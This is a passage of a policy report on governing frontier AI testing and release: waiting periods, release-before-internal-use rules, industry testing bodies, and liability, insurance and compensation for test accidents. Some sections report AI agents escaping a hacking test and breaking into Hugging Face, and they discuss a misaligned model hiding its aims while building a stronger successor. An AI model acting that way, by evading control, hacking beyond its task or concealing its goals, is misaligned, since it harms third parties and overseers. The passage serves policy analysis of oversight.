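| 14 days | 37 days | About 2 weeks |
| 60 days | 126 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) |

These estimates of the delay come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human ability. They measure different milestones with versions of the same forecasting model, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

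Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. The required wait is probably longer, because in Gould and Bostock's figures a wait 4.3 times as long produces a delay only 3.4 times as long.

This objection is strong against the wait as a way of slowing AI down, but weaker against it as time for testing. Sixty days would be longer than nearly all the recent periods in the table. For slowing AI down, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research about as good as the wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). A cap takes effect immediately but doesn't require any testing.

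### Public release before research use

In November, Brinton proposed a different rule, which would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. In December, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, added that a model would have to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor.

In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the argument for taking the risk of a public release before the greater risk of letting a model build its successor. A company that can't trust its safeguards against ordinary users shouldn't trust the model to build its successor. AI Futures Notes similarly argues that if a misaligned model does the research that produces a much stronger one, careful tests before the stronger model's release may come too late. The stronger model could hide its aims,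 or the pressure on the company to release it could be too strong to resist. Public use would also let many more people find the model's faults.

This is the most ambitious form of the case for learning through use, and the main objection to it is that strangers could misuse the model. The rule would increase that risk by rewarding early release, because a company would need to publish a model before its researchers could benefit from it. AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying public release probably helps prevent misuse in the near term. It says the rule's largest drawback may instead be that rivals could use the released model for their own research or train on its output.

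Filters would prevent some misuse but weaken the test. If releasing Fable 5 counted as releasing Mythos 5, the public would use the filtered version of the model while researchers inside the company used the unfiltered one. Months of public use would reveal a good deal about how the model usually behaves, but little about what it does without the filters.

### An industry testing body

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in a July essay, basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test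 one another's models.

A shared testing body could remove some of the pressure described above. If every developer has to go through the same tests, none can launch sooner by skipping them, and the testers can keep improving their methods instead of starting over with each company a week before a release. Musk's version would give testers a strong motive to find faults. It would also show each company how close its rivals are, which in the race models can make everyone less careful.

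The main objection came from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a model's problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including measurement standards and an obligation to fix what the testers find. Without these, she warned, testing could become a checkbox exercise. Karpf has a more basic objection. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

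METR worked on GPT-5.6 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. An industry body that needed the same approval could tell the public only what its members allowed. Amodei's proposed law would go further than the industry's plan by requiring testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and letting officials block a model's release or internal use. Lifland supports giving officials that power but expects disputes over it, because risk assessment isn't yet advanced enough to settle when a model is too dangerous.

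Timing also matters, because a body that examines models only before release would not have seen Mythos Preview until Anthropic's staff had been working with it for weeks.

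## Who should pay, judged against drug trials and liability law

Whoever tests a model, somebody has to pay for the work and for any damage it does. Four principles for dividing the bill are common in law and ethics:

- Whoever creates a risk pays for the harm.
- Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pays for it.
- Whoever benefits from the activity pays.
- Nobody should have to bear a risk without agreeing to it.

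### Four answers for one damaged firm

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to build a sealed network for a hacking test of an AI model, and the contractor accidentally leaves the network connected to the internet. The model breaks into a small software firm through a web page the firm had left exposed, and the firm spends $1 million on repairs.

If whoever creates the risk pays, the developer owes the firm $1 million, because it chose to run a dangerous model. The developer might recover some of the money from the contractor.

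Suppose the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply should pay. Which party that is depends on how many possible victims we count. Say the contractor could have found the open connection with a $5,000 check, and the firm could have fixed its page for $500. If we count only this firm, it could have prevented the harm more cheaply and should get nothing. But nobody knew beforehand which firm the model would attack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into an application through an exposed page. If all 9,000 had needed a $500 repair, the repairs would have cost $4.5 million, far more than the contractor's check.

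If those who benefit from a test pay for it, the developer, its customers and the public share the cost. The developer gets a better product, its customers get a safer one, and the public gets a warning about the hazard. Taxpayers might then owe a few hundred thousand dollars for a contractor's mistake. That seems wrong when carelessness caused the accident, but the principle works better for the ordinary cost of a careful test.

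Under the consent principle, paying afterwards isn't enough, because the developer needed the firm's permission before exposing it to the risk. Developers can sometimes get that permission. Many companies already invite hackers to attack certain systems and pay them for the flaws they find, and a developer could recruit test targets the same way. But it couldn't get permission from everyone an escaped model might reach, so a strict version of this principle would ban any hacking test with some chance of escape.

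| Principle | Who pays the $1 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of the risk | Developer | Unclear when several parties contributed |
| Cheapest preventer | Contractor, or the firm if we count only one victim | Can blame a victim who had no reason to expect an attack |
| Beneficiaries | Developer, customers and taxpayers | Makes carelessness cheaper |
| Consent | Payment doesn't settle the matter | Nobody can ask strangers they can't identify |

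### How drug trials divide the cost

Medicine has worked on the same problem for decades. A new drug goes through phases that resemble staged deployment, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives typical figures for them.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Whether it works, and side effects | About 33% |
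| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Benefits and side effects in a larger group | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Rare and long-term effects | – |

Multiplying these rates gives about 6%, so drug companies spend most of their testing money on products they will never sell. Even a large phase 3 trial misses rare harms. By the 3/N rule, a side effect seen in none of 3,000 participants could still affect one patient in 1,000, so monitoring continues after approval.

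The company that wants to sell a drug usually pays for its trials, though governments and charities fund many others. The company also pays for part of the official review; in the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data. A drug's patent can be extended by up to five years to make up for time lost in testing and review, so patients and their insurers pay for some of the delay through higher prices. AI developers get no such extension, and it would be worth little for a model that will be outdated within months.

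Before a trial starts, an independent committee reviews the plan. Researchers then explain the risks to each participant, who can refuse or leave at any time. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) compares three codes of research ethics. All three require informed consent, but only the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's international code, requires compensation and treatment for people harmed by the research.

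Countries have different rules on compensating people injured in drug trials. In Germany, the company or institution running a trial must take out insurance that pays injured participants even if nobody was at fault, with at least €500,000 available per person for death or permanent disability. Under industry guidelines, British drug companies promise to compensate injured participants without proof of negligence. US federal law doesn't require compensation. For research with more than minimal risk, it only requires researchers to state on the consent form whether injured participants would receive any.

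A 2006 drug trial in London shows why insurance matters. Six healthy men suffered organ failure after their first dose of TGN1412, and its developer, a small company called TeGenero, became insolvent within months. The men had received their doses only minutes apart. Experts later advised giving a high-risk new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to others, which is a form of staged deployment.

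The comparison with drug trials works fairly well for a restricted pilot, whose users know they are trying something new and can stop, but it fails for a capability test that escapes. A drug trial protects the people enrolled in it, and its doctors know whom to examine if something goes wrong. Hugging Face had not enrolled or consented, and it couldn't withdraw. A closer medical parallel is a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, because a leak can infect people who have never heard of the research.

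### What consent to a release could mean

In a 2016 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher asked why we would insist on a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug when nobody asked for any before the iPhone was released. He was discussing van de Poel's proposal to treat the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. On this view, society is experimenting anyway, because some effects appear only when a technology is widely used, and its only choice is whether to do so responsibly.

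Van de Poel gives several reasons why individual consent doesn't work well for such experiments. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. If all of them had to agree, one person could block something that would greatly benefit everyone else. The information they would need may also not exist yet. A patient can usually learn which side effects are possible, but nobody could have told the public in advance what a new AI model would do.

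He therefore replaces individual consent with weaker conditions. A democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and the people affected must be informed about it, have some influence over how it runs, and be able to withdraw. Because a majority could vote to sacrifice a minority, he also requires protection for vulnerable people, a fair division of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. His full list has 16 conditions.

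AI releases in 2026 met some of these conditions. Developers scaled up in steps, monitored use, and showed that they could withdraw a model. One condition requires developers to use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks first, which supports testing before release, but not indefinitely. The releases did less well on approval. US officials, who answer to an elected government, approved GPT-5.6, but they published no criteria and the public had no say.

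Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. A customer can cancel a subscription, but someone who gets a fraudulent call from an AI-generated voice can't opt out of other people's use of the technology. For such people, consent could mean at most that a legislature they elect has decided which risks developers may impose, and that somebody compensates them if they are harmed. That is much less than a trial participant gets, so compensation matters more.

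### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. By a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a hacking test on an unsealed network has a 5% chance of causing damage of 100, and sealing the network costs 1 and lowers the chance to 1%. Sealing prevents 4 in average damage for a cost of 1, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the developer seals the network and an accident happens anyway, the victim bears the loss of 100, an average of 1 across all sealed tests.

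Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. It still seals the network, because paying 1 for the seal and an average of 1 in damages is cheaper than paying 5 without the seal. But each test now costs it 2 instead of 1, so it stops running tests it values at less than 2.

Negligence is also hard to prove when the defendant has the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the developers whose models caused the 2026 incidents also held the main records of them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how fault-based rules are hard to apply when the cause of an injury is inside an opaque algorithm. *Acting with AI* (2026) concludes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how people and an AI system interacted is truly unavailable.

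*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares agents that escape their developers' control to chemicals that leak into rivers, for which British law imposes strict liability. It also mentions the objection that AI researchers are already trying to make their systems safe. This is a good reason to hesitate before convicting a developer without proof of fault, but a weaker reason to make the victim pay for the harm, since the victim did nothing wrong either.

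Liability for harm after release is more complicated because users also make choices. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam emails is more to blame than the developer, but is much harder to find. Strict liability for defective products may not help victims much, because most complaints about a model's behaviour would probably concern faulty design or missing warnings. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that American courts have moved back towards negligence for those defects, and a victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design or an adequate warning was possible.

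Neither rule helps if the developer can't pay. Compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available, and insurers can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making developers alone liable, up to a cap and without proof of fault, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents not caused by a product.

In the American system for covering nuclear accidents, each reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of around $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how safe the others are, but victims or taxpayers have to cover any damage above the cap.

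| Rule | Accident in a careful test | Accident in a careless test | Harm after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victim pays | Developer pays, if the victim can prove carelessness | Victim pays, unless a careless developer or user can be made to |
| Strict liability | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays, until its money runs out |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Insurer pays, from developers' premiums | Insurer pays, and may raise the developer's premium | Insurer pays, up to the limit of the policy |

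Smaller accidents may need less reform. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI damage seen so far, but some of those policies belong to the victims. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that private insurance is more efficient than no-fault liability, as with car accidents and medical bills. If potential victims buy the insurance, they pay premiums to cover the risks of other people's experiments, and the developer has no extra reason to be careful unless the insurer can sue the developer afterwards.

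### Claims and bills since the incidents

Hugging Face could try to recover its costs under California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a hacked system claim for losses, including the expense of checking what the intruder changed. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers building security tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The computing power would be worth about 14 times the likely cost of OpenAI's own investigation, and it would mostly go toward protecting the public rather than covering Hugging Face's losses. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand.

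On 29 September, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses the company of unfairly "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and wants a court order against further unauthorised access. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident.

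The case may depend on whether OpenAI "knowingly" caused the break-in, as the computer crime law requires. LASST argues that OpenAI's staff either knew or deliberately avoided knowing, since they had turned off the models' safeguards and set them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes another California law, in force since January, under which a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

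California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit against OpenAI on 16 November. His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole, and wants it to give up profits from the risky practices. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first such suit by a state over the hack.

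Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, also reports OpenAI's reply that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a poor defence against a charge of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless. Both suits are at an early stage. Even if both succeed, Hugging Face may receive nothing, because they mainly seek court orders, penalties and profits rather than damages for the company.

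States have also sued over harm after release. Florida's case, filed in June, includes claims of negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Face First State Lawsuit Over AI Safety* (2026). Eight more states sued in October. The privacy group EPIC argued in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption". EPIC is right, but a victim still has to fit an AI accident into laws that legislators wrote with human wrongdoers in mind.

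The European Union's updated product liability law covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds the maker strictly liable for defects. But only individuals can claim, so the software firm in the example could not. The law also doesn't cover a research model that its developer never puts on the market or into service, such as the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

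In the US Congress, several proposals would make developers pay more often, but none had become law by mid-November.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking |
| CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Lori Trahan | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers |
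| Senate negotiators' draft | Require developers to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models |
| Democrats' plans for 2027 | Require independent testing, and address company liability |

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley–Murphy bill. Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Trahan's proposal. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington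 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, this could include the California law that LASST relies on, which could make developers harder to sue even though the bill is meant to make them more careful.

The Democrats' plans have better prospects than they did in the summer because the party won both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the bills could follow when the party takes control in January. The president could still veto them.

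### The people who do the testing

Some of the burden falls on people who read or write disturbing material to teach a model to avoid it. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for one of OpenAI's safety filters. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour. One worker said he suffered from recurring visions after reading a passage.

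These workers agreed to the job, which seems to satisfy the consent principle, but a drug trial's ethics committee would also ask whether they understood the risk, whether they could leave without losing income they badly needed, and who would treat them if they became ill later. Nobody has published a count of AI testers with psychological injuries. The closest figure comes from social media, where Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by more than 11,000 American content moderators, or about $4,600 each before legal fees.

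Red-teamers who look for jailbreaks usually face less disturbing material, but many of them are unpaid. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of filters. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, an average of about $15 an hour, but all of it went to four people. The others chose to take part and may have enjoyed it, so their lack of pay is hardly an injustice, but it means a developer's accounts can understate the work that went into testing its safeguards.

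### What taxpayers contribute

UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, or about £1 per person in Britain. Congress gave its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024, its first year, or about 3 cents per person. OpenAI may have spent nearly that much on computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone.

There is a good argument for some public funding. When UK AISI finds a flaw in a model's safeguards, people in every country where the model is available are safer, and no single company would pay for that. Public money also lets testers publish bad results without worrying about losing a customer. But the developer gets free expert help with a product it will sell, and British taxpayers pay for work that mostly protects people elsewhere.

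One compromise, borrowed from drug regulation, is to charge developers a fee for each review. At the FDA's rate of $4.3 million, fees from about 20 major model releases a year would roughly match UK AISI's budget. The fee should go to the government, and the developer shouldn't choose the tester. Otherwise, testers would have a reason to please the companies that pay them.

Publicly funded testers can also cause accidents. In a test by UK AISI, agents targeted an open-source maintainer. If whoever creates a risk should pay for it, British taxpayers owe that maintainer something.

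### Whether liability would discourage testing

A developer that has to pay for every test accident might respond by testing less. Suppose the pilot in the earlier example also causes average harm of 2 to outsiders, on top of its cost of 3. Piloting is still worth +0.8 to society, compared with −10.2 for releasing at once. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm after release saves 16 × 0.25 = 4 by piloting. It will run the pilot if it pays nothing for test accidents, because the pilot then costs it only 3. If it has to pay for them in full, the pilot costs it 5, so it skips the pilot and releases the system at once.

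Making the developer strictly liable only for test accidents would therefore leave everyone worse off here. Strict liability works better if it also covers harm after release. If the developer has to pay for more than 5/16 (about 31%) of that harm, it runs the pilot even though it must also pay for all the damage the pilot does. Requiring the test by law would also work, as long as the developer can't avoid it by moving the work abroad.

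Disclosure is a separate problem. Suppose a developer discovers that its model damaged a firm that hasn't noticed, and that the damage comes to D. Reporting it costs the developer D. If it stays quiet, it has a probability q of being found out, and then it pays D plus a penalty F for hiding the accident. Staying quiet is cheaper unless

q(D + F) > D.

With q = 25%, the penalty for hiding harm must be more than three times the damage. If a law made developers pay for harm but set no penalty for hiding it, they would therefore gain by hiding it.

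Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and others. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could waive fines for a developer that promptly reports an accident and hands over its records. It shouldn't waive compensation, because victims would then bear the losses in order to give the developer a reason to report.

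A shared fund would compensate victims whom liability law does not. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits over side effects were driving American vaccine makers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents finances it. The leading AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to the risky tests they run, and it could compensate a firm that was attacked even if nobody could trace the attack to a particular developer.

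Such a fund would make accidents cheaper for whoever causes them, since careful rivals would share the bill. To limit this, the fund could charge developers more after an accident and recover the whole cost from any that had been careless or hidden what happened. The fund would also have to be large enough to cover the damage. A levy that raised $50 million a year could pay for dozens of incidents like the one in the example, but not for an attack that shut down a hospital network or a power grid.
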